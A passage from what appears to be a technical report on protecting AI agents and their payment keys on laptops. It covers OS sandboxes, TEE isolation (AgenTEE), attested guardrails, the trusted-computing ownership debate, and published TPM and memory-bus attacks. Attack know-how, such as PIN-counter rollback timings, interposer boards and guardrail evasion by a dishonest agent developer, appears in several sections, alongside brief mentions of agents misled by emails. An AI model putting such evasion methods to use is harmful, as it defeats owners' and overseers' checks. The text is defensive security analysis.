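macOS also asks the user before an app opens certain folders, such as Documents. This helps less with agents that run in a terminal window, because they generally inherit whatever access the user has already given to the terminal app. Apple requires its stricter App Sandbox for programs from the Mac App Store, but command-line agents usually come from elsewhere.

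No sandbox on either system can check whether a payment is acceptable. If the policy lets the agent reach the payment service, the agent can send an order for 20 euros or 20,000. The company should block the agent from the service's address and allow only the mediator to reach it, so that the mediator checks every order against the rules.

### Isolating an agent from the operating system

These sandboxes depend on the operating system, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove them. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect an agent from the operating system itself. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which runs virtual machines called realms in memory that the main operating system and hypervisor can't read.

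AgenTEE puts the agent's code, the model and each outside application in separate realms. To supply one of these parts, a company first starts a realm with publicly available software. The realm connects to the supplier and sends signed evidence of what it has loaded. If the evidence is right, the supplier sends its secrets, such as the weights or the system prompt. The realms then check one another and exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system can't read.

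Excluding the hypervisor from the trusted computing base removes about 300,000 lines of code from it. The firmware that enforces the separation between realms has about 27,000 lines.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small models. They compared AgenTEE with the same parts running as ordinary programs, and took the median of nine requests:

| Agent and model | Ordinary programs | AgenTEE | Slowdown |
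|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 s | 98.3 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 s | 289.6 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 s | 170.8 s | 4.2% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 s | 485.2 s | 4.9% |

For the last row, Abdollahi and colleagues give 4.08%, but their times work out to 4.9%. In their summary, they put the overhead for the whole request below 5.15%. The model's own computation slowed by up to 6.57%. This maximum was for the chatbot with GPT-2 Medium, where the ordinary version happened to spend more than a second outside the model.

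The 5% slowdown is small, but the answers took between one and a half and eight minutes. The models ran on the CPU of a small development board, and the larger model file was only 773 megabytes. The measurements don't cover GPUs or NPUs, which Abdollahi and colleagues expect a coming extension of CCA to let a realm use safely. The board ran an open-source prototype, and the paper states that nobody yet sells hardware with CCA. That is hard to reconcile with the *AgenTEE* project page, which describes this kind of protection as "practical today".

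AgenTEE could protect a mediator well. The payment application could sit in its own realm with the payment key and the spending rules, where neither the agent nor a compromised kernel could change them. But the employee's requests still pass through an ordinary app outside the realms, and Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users can trust that part of their device. Malware there could enter a request in the employee's name. The isolation also doesn't prevent the agent from being misled by an email that arrives through the proper channel.

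### Proving that a guardrail ran

The payment service might want evidence that the company's agent uses a mediator. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that produces such evidence for a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or actions. The system was designed for online chatbots, whose users otherwise have only the developer's word that any guardrail exists.

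1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent.
2. A TEE loads the wrapper and records its hash.
3. The developer then loads the agent, whose code and prompt stay private.
4. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the question and answer.
5. The user compares the wrapper's hash with one calculated from the public code, and checks that the signature covers this particular answer.

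Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw. They changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed evidence in 100 trials, and the answer in another 100 trials. Verification detected every change. The protected version took 34% longer on average. Signing added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could verify the result in 5 milliseconds.

The tests ran on Amazon's servers, with a TEE that AI laptops don't have, and the agent used an OpenAI model over the internet. Renting a large enough server cost 18.5 times as much as renting a small ordinary one. A laptop would have different costs, and a simple mediator needs far less memory than a whole agent. The mediator might fit in a VBS enclave on Windows, since it doesn't need the NPU.

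The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may be inaccurate. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it, and would then have a valid proof for each of those answers. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise this kind of check as proof of safety.

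The agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the protected area, because the TEE doesn't measure the agent. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add a prompt but no code, which would rule out many useful agents.

Some of these problems are smaller for payments. A rule that refuses amounts above 200 euros can apply that limit accurately, and reading its source code doesn't help anyone get a 300-euro payment past it. But the payment service must also reject orders that arrive without a proof. Otherwise, a misled agent that has another credential can leave the proof out.

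### Who sets the rules

The discussion so far assumes that the company wants these rules on its own laptop. The same hardware can enforce someone else's rules against the machine's owner, and people have objected to that since long before AI agents existed.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made the objection in a widely read FAQ on "trusted computing" in 2002 and 2003. He argued that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. Much of his argument was economic. If a word processor could lock its documents so that only approved programs opened them, a customer who wanted to switch to a competitor would have to abandon years of documents or ask for permission.

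Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" in a 2002 essay. He objected that a computer that keeps keys secret from its owner, and uses them to prove things to others, can block what the owner wants to do.

The owner of a machine with a TPM can still run any software and decline to send a quote, which is the usual reply to this concern. But the freedom to decline is of little use if every bank and employer demands a quote from an approved system.

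That possibility came up again in 2023, when engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity. It would have let websites ask a visitor's browser for a signed statement about the device and software, issued by a party such as the operating system's maker. Google wanted to help sites detect bots and fraud. Critics, including the browser makers Mozilla and Brave, feared that sites would shut out unusual browsers and operating systems. The engineers had considered a safeguard in which the browser would withhold the statement in a small share of visits, so that any site requiring it would lose those visits. Google dropped the proposal that November.

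Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested a different compromise in 2003. "Owner override" would let the owner, but not malware, make the computer report any state the owner chose. Attestation would still protect the owner against malware, but outsiders couldn't use it to dictate what software the owner runs. An employer could still rely on attestation from its laptops, because it owns them. But a payment service could no longer tell whether a private customer had modified the agent, and a model publisher would get no protection from the customer. No protocol can satisfy both an owner who wants to choose what the computer reports and an outsider who needs the report to be true.

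**An employer's laptop** is the easier case. The company bought the machine, it bears the loss if the agent pays a false invoice, and it can reasonably decide which agents run and what they may spend. The employee's main interest is privacy. A mediator's log can show what the employee asked the agent to do all day, and Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* presents this visibility as a benefit for IT and security teams. A company could log only the agent's actions, not the conversations, and still have enough to investigate a bad payment. If employees use their own laptops, the company could confine its rules to a separate work account or virtual machine.

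The owner of a private laptop should write the mediator's rules. A payment service may reasonably want to limit its own losses, but its servers can enforce a spending cap without learning anything about the customer's computer. It needs attestation only for rules that it can't check from its side, such as a requirement that an approved agent wrote the order. Those rules could also do the most damage to competition. If a large payment service accepted orders only from three approved agents, a customer who had written their own agent, or who preferred an unusual operating system, would be in roughly the position that Anderson described.

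AgenTEE is designed to hide an agent's prompt and code from whoever controls the device, including a malicious user. That protects the supplier's work and may make the agent harder to trick. It also means that a person could have an agent at home that reads their mail and spends their money under instructions they aren't allowed to see, which wasn't part of the older dispute. A signed hash doesn't help much, because it only confirms that the instructions are the ones the supplier chose. The owner can still limit what the agent does, as long as they keep control of the mediator and its rules.

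## Which attackers the hardware stops

A trojan, an attacker in the kernel, the laptop's owner and a thief with a soldering iron would each be able to compromise the company's laptop to a different extent. The table assumes an AI laptop whose TPM holds the agent's payment key and whose model runs in ordinary main memory.

| Attacker | Copy the payment key? | Get a false order signed? | Copy the model? | Fake a report about the model? |
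|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malicious program | No | Usually, on Windows | Yes, if the employee's account can read the files | Not without a further flaw |
| Administrator or kernel control | Not without a flaw in the TPM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Not without a flaw in the TPM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine open on a bench | Yes, on AMD machines open to voltage attacks | Yes, after finding the PIN | Yes, after unlocking the disk | Yes, with some separate TPM chips |

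The TPM prevents almost everyone from copying the payment key, at least until someone opens the case. It does much less for the model.

### Malicious programs and kernel attackers

A trojan in the employee's account can't copy the payment key, but it can usually use the key to sign. On Apple's M1, it could also use timing measurements to tell when the agent is busy.

Keys that ordinary software creates are less safe, even if nobody reads the file they are in. In 2025 Gregory Price, a Linux kernel engineer at Meta, discovered that AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zeros instead of random numbers. Intel, AMD's main rival, says in its security report that under heavy load, two forms of the RDSEED instruction ran out of randomness but still reported success. A program that created a key at that moment could have produced one that an attacker could guess. The TPM has its own random number generator,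 which is another reason to let it create the agent's keys.

To gain more power, a trojan has to get into the kernel. The NPU driver is one possible way in, because it runs with high privileges and ordinary programs can send it work. Intel has already had to fix flaws in its NPU driver that could allow this, so the company using the laptops should install NPU driver updates as promptly as Windows updates, even where nobody uses the NPU.

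An attacker who controls the kernel still has to get past the Windows hypervisor to reach VBS keys and enclaves. A flaw in that protection, like the enclave flaw Microsoft patched in January 2025, could affect a very large number of Windows laptops. But Microsoft can fix such a flaw with an ordinary update, which isn't true of many chip flaws.

### An owner with time

The owner can do everything a kernel attacker can, and can also refuse updates. If AMD or Intel fixes a flaw in a security processor's firmware, an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old version.

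Research on servers gives some idea of what a patient owner might achieve without opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers first used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on AMD's secure processor. They then used a second flaw, in the controller for the chip's fuses, to read the seed of its attestation keys. (Fuses are tiny one-time switches that store a chip's permanent secrets.)

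SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, had another software problem in 2025. It relies on a table that records which virtual machine may use each part of memory. The table is so large that it has to be in main memory, where its own entries protect it. Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich discovered an attack, which they called RMPocalypse, that uses a short period during setup when this protection was incomplete and a malicious hypervisor could change the table.

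Intel uses RMPocalypse to promote its own chips. It counts 55 flaws in AMD's confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, 19 of them found by outsiders, and 31 in its own, 5 of them found by outsiders. Intel competes with AMD, and the counts also depend on how hard people looked for flaws and how much each company published.

AI laptops don't offer SEV-SNP, so neither attack works on them directly. But the secure processor in AMD laptops checks the NPU's firmware and can also host the TPM. A similar flaw in that processor could let an owner copy the TPM's keys and load false NPU firmware without any tools.

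### Listening to a separate TPM chip

A separate TPM chip exchanges data with the processor over wires on the motherboard, and someone who opens the laptop can intercept that data. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier researchers had bypassed disk encryption this way. During a normal startup, the TPM unseals the disk key and sends it to the processor, so the attacker only has to record it.

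With a startup PIN, the TPM won't release the disk key to a thief who doesn't know the PIN. Even without one, a thief who taps the wires between the TPM and the processor can't read the payment key, because the TPM signs with it internally and never sends it out. The thief can still intercept a sealed API key, which crosses those wires whenever the agent needs it.

*Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have also reset separate TPM chips. A reset returns the PCRs to zero. An attacker who can reset the chip while the computer keeps running can then extend the PCRs with the hashes of the approved startup files, which are often public. The TPM would then sign a genuine quote for a startup that never took place.

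Most computers now have a built-in TPM, which doesn't have these exposed wires. Intel advertises this as an advantage of its own version.

### Taking the keys out of a built-in TPM

Built-in TPMs have a different weakness. They have no permanent storage of their own, so they keep their data in the flash chip that holds the startup firmware. The data is encrypted, and its safety depends on a secret inside the processor.

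Jacob and colleagues briefly disturbed the supply voltage of AMD processors to obtain the secret that protects the TPM's stored data. An attacker needs two to three hours with the machine and can then read everything the TPM has stored, including signing keys and sealed secrets, even if a PIN or PCR values protected them.

A thief could then copy the payment key to another computer and return the laptop before anyone missed it. If the company later created a new key in the same TPM, the thief would only need to read the flash chip again to copy that one too. A firmware update can't simply undo the theft, because the stolen secret is tied to the processor. The safe remedy is to replace the processor, which on most laptops means replacing the motherboard.

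The attack also defeated BitLocker in its TPM-only mode. With a startup PIN, BitLocker was still as strong as the PIN, but the attacker could guess without the TPM's limit on wrong attempts, so a long passphrase would protect the disk but a short number wouldn't. With systemd-cryptenroll, a Linux tool, breaking the TPM left the disk unprotected even if the user had set a PIN. The tool's maintainers quickly began discussing fixes with the researchers.

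### Making the TPM forget wrong guesses

Some of the same researchers published a cheaper attack in November 2026 that works on current laptops. Werling and colleagues erased the TPM's count of wrong PINs but didn't copy any keys.

A built-in TPM keeps its count of wrong guesses in encrypted data on the flash chip. A thief can't edit the data, but can save a copy and put it back after a few wrong guesses to reset the count. To prevent this, many laptops have a flash chip with a counter that should only go up. If the counter and the data don't match, the TPM rejects the data as old.

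Seven of the nine computers the researchers tested detected a simple restored copy. The other two, both AMD desktops without such a counter, accepted it. To get past the counter on two laptops, the researchers unsoldered the flash chip and put a small board between it and the motherboard. The board's main part was a microcontroller that costs about five dollars.

On the HP OmniBook 3, a Copilot+ PC with an AMD processor, the board stopped the counter from going up. AMD's processor doesn't check afterwards whether the counter has increased. Intel's processors do check, but the Winbond flash chip in the Framework Laptop 13 can reveal the key that authenticates its replies if its voltage drops briefly. With that key, the board could report any count.

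These are the longest times an attacker would need to find a PIN made of digits:

| Length of PIN | With the usual ten-minute delays | Windows Hello, after the attack | BitLocker, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 digits | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 digits | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

Windows Hello, the normal way to sign in to Windows, allows five guesses before it requires a restart. BitLocker allows all 32 that the TPM permits, so guessing is much faster. BitLocker accepts a four-digit PIN only if an administrator has lowered the minimum. Some of the tested laptops had delays of two hours instead of ten minutes, which made ordinary guessing 12 times slower but did not affect the attack.

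A thief who finds the employee's Windows Hello PIN can also use the keys it protects. If the company accepts this PIN in place of a fingerprint for payments above 200 euros, a thief who steals a laptop with a four-digit PIN could approve such payments within two days. The company should require a longer PIN, preferably with letters, and cancel the payment key as soon as an employee reports a laptop missing.

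The attack probably also weakens limits that rely on a TPM's permanent counters or clock. The TPM stores the counters and the clock's state with the rest of its data, so restoring an old copy would presumably restore those too. An owner could then extend a licence for 1,000 hours of use, or reset the count that limits how many files an agent may delete offline. Werling and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

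None of the companies has committed to fixing the underlying flaws. The researchers think AMD could fix its part with a firmware update, but Winbond needs to change its hardware. Microsoft is raising its recommended minimum for Windows Hello PINs to six digits. The researchers would also have Windows lock the PIN permanently after 32 wrong guesses, since an employee who has forgotten it can reset it through a Microsoft account.

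Choosing Pluton as the TPM wouldn't help, because on AMD laptops it uses the counter in the same way. Microsoft is also phasing out Pluton's TPM function on AMD and Qualcomm processors, according to a notice it added to its documentation in July 2026. Those laptops will use the chipmaker's own built-in TPM or a separate chip instead. A company that planned to keep its agents' keys in Pluton should check which TPM its next laptops will have.

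### Attacks on a server's memory

A CPU TEE encrypts its data before writing it to main memory. In 2025, researchers showed three attacks that bypassed this encryption on servers, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

The Battering RAM board costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. It makes two memory addresses point to the same location in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe memory traffic. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

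*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. Current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so a listener can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

For example, suppose a program looks up one of 16 numbers in a table for every four bits of its secret key. A listener who knows the encrypted form of each number can tell which one the program used, and so learns four bits of the key. After 64 lookups, the listener has the whole 256-bit key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key in roughly this way while the server signed a single report.

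TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the researchers used to move the data they wanted onto the memory module they were watching. The owner has this control, but a thief may not. TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and WireTap takes less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

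| Attack | Memory type | Affected Intel processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | Access to read and change data protected by SGX |
| WireTap | DDR4 | 3rd-generation Xeon | A key that signs false SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | A key that signs false SGX and TDX reports |

TEE.fail also works on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it can't hide the signals on the wires to the memory. Chuang and colleagues used those signals to take signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

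Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors and treats physical attacks of this kind as outside the technology's security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no fix. According to Intel (2025), 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have an integrity mode that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but that mode doesn't stop an attacker who only reads memory traffic without changing it. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption of existing processors through an update.

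### What carries over to laptops

The attacks on TPMs apply directly to laptops, and *Hello Again* demonstrates one on two current models. The memory attacks have worked only on servers.

Many thin laptops have memory chips soldered to the motherboard, with no slot for an attacker's board. Soldering makes the attack harder but probably not impossible. Werling and colleagues unsoldered a flash chip without much trouble, though a memory chip has far more contacts and carries much faster signals.

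More importantly, AI laptops lack these TEEs, so they hold no attestation key of this kind to steal. Their owners can also get the weights with software alone, so they have no reason to attack the hardware physically.

According to Intel, memory encryption on business laptops protects against a thief who removes the memory or restarts the computer to read what is left in it. This matters most when a laptop is lost or stolen in sleep mode, with the model and an API key still in memory.

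The attacks are more serious for a workstation with a Xeon processor and an NVIDIA card, which was the best available way to hide weights from a customer. The customer controls the kernel, can reach the memory slots and has as much time as they want. A publisher could still use such a machine to protect its model from a careless employee or malware, but shouldn't rely on it to protect a valuable model from a determined owner.

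Future laptops may face the same problem. The SGX that Intel once put in consumer processors resisted these attacks because it encrypted data differently on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. An 8-gigabyte model wouldn't fit in 512 megabytes, so a chipmaker that wants to protect large models on laptops would have to find a way to combine the older SGX's resistance to these attacks with a much larger protected memory.

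### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a stolen file

A thief who steals an attestation key can sign false reports about any number of machines, and verifiers will accept them until they learn that the key is no longer trustworthy. The damage from a stolen file, by contrast, is limited to what the file contains.

Suppose the publisher's licence server releases the key for the weights only to computers that prove they run the approved program inside a TEE. An owner with a stolen attestation key signs a report that describes such a computer. The signature is valid, so the server sends the key for the weights to the owner's ordinary software, and the owner doesn't have to break into the TEE meant to hold them. The owner can also do this for other people, even if their computers have no TEE.

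Chuang and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's confidential computing in a very similar way. They used their stolen Intel key to sign a false report about a protected virtual machine, then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer. The two reports passed the checks while the researchers' AI programs ran without protection. They never stole NVIDIA's key, but the GPU's report was only useful together with a genuine one from the CPU.

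The damage from a stolen attestation key depends a lot on which keys the verifier accepts. The company in the running example has registered one key for each of its 500 laptops, so a thief with one of these keys can impersonate one laptop. A publisher that sells to strangers will more likely accept any key that the chipmaker has certified. It can limit its losses by counting the requests made with each key, since a key used to request 300 licences in a week clearly doesn't belong to one customer's computer.

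Some services that use TEEs have started to accept only machines in known data centres, or only processors on an approved list. Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation reports to find out how well the machine is physically protected. That makes sense for a cloud service, but not for a laptop, whose owner is meant to have physical access to it.

### Updates, new keys and revocation

After an attack, the company first has to fix the flaw, then replace any keys the attacker may have copied and make sure that nobody accepts the old ones. If it creates new keys before fixing the flaw, an attacker can copy those just as easily.

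A firmware update can fix some flaws. For example, AMD could probably make its processors check the counter in the flash chip. In other cases, the attacker has a secret that no update replaces. AMD's server processors compute their attestation keys from a permanent seed and the firmware version, so a machine with new firmware gets a new key. But someone who has the seed, as in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, can also compute the new key and use it to sign a false report that an old, vulnerable machine has the latest firmware. A verifier that learns of such a leak should stop trusting the processor, whatever firmware version it reports.

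To cancel a certified key, the manufacturer adds its certificate to a revocation list, which verifiers should download regularly. For TEE.fail, researchers set up an automated service that signed false reports with a genuine Intel key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. Verifiers that downloaded the new list rejected the reports, but a verification tool that came with the service still accepted them because it had an old copy.

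A verifier should therefore reject a list that is more than, say, a day old. It also helps that the researchers used their key in public. A criminal would use a stolen key quietly, and Intel can't revoke a key if nobody knows about the theft.

The company also needs a rule for when to reject laptops with old firmware. A TPM's quote includes its firmware version, so the verifier can check which laptops have installed a fix. Rejecting the old version on the day of the update would stop all 500 agents from working, but if the verifier never rejected it, an attacker could keep a vulnerable laptop in use indefinitely.

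For a serious flaw, a reasonable compromise is to block payments from laptops on the old version immediately, allow less risky actions for two weeks, and then reject the old version entirely. If 450 laptops have updated by then, the IT department has 50 left to deal with. If the flaw could have exposed keys, each laptop should also create and register a new payment key after updating. The verifier has to keep a record of which keys are older than the fix, because a quote from an updated laptop doesn't show what happened to its keys before the update.

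### If the signature algorithm fails

Everything so far depends on attackers being unable to forge a signature through mathematics alone. Most device keys use RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key signature today. These are secure only as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one.

An attacker who could calculate a private key from its public key wouldn't need to steal a laptop. They could take the public key from the agent's certificate, calculate the private payment key and sign orders from anywhere. They could also calculate the manufacturer's private key and certify TPMs that don't exist. Revoking individual keys wouldn't help, because every key of that type would be unsafe.

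This concern has become more urgent. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing AI models it had not yet released. The flaws are mathematical, so better software won't remove them. The companies had already informed the US government, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

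They didn't name the affected algorithms, so the company can't tell from the announcement whether its laptops' keys are affected. They are also keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. However, Anthropic and OpenAI support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. The US standards for it use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. This suggests that the problem is in the older public-key algorithms, which include RSA and elliptic curves. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

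A laptop is harder to move than a website, because some of its keys and checks are built into the hardware. Intel has made the change in stages:

| Intel processors | What uses post-quantum methods |
|---|---|
| Core Ultra Series 1 | Checks on updates to the processor's microcode, and memory encryption |
| Core Ultra 200V | Checks on the security engine's firmware |
| Xeon 6 with performance cores | Checks on microcode, and memory encryption |
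| All new platforms by 2030 | Everything, according to Intel's plan |

Starting with firmware makes sense because an attacker who could forge Intel's signature on it could replace the code that all later measurements depend on. These features help the processor recognise genuine code from Intel, but they don't mean that the built-in TPM can sign a quote or a payment order with a post-quantum key. Intel still describes its work on the new signature standards as in progress.

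A buyer should therefore ask the TPM's maker (Microsoft, a chipmaker or the supplier of a separate chip) whether the TPM checks its own firmware updates with a post-quantum signature. The buyer should also ask whether it can create post-quantum keys, including the attestation key, and whether the manufacturer's certificate for that key is post-quantum too. A laptop bought in 2026 may still be in use in 2031, and if only its firmware updates are protected, its quotes will be open to forgery.

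In the meantime, the agent could sign each payment order twice, once with the TPM's key and once with a post-quantum key. Software would keep the post-quantum key in a file or, if Windows supports the algorithm there, behind the hypervisor. The payment service would require both signatures, so a thief who copied the post-quantum key would still need the TPM, and someone who could break RSA or elliptic curves would still need to get the post-quantum key from the laptop.
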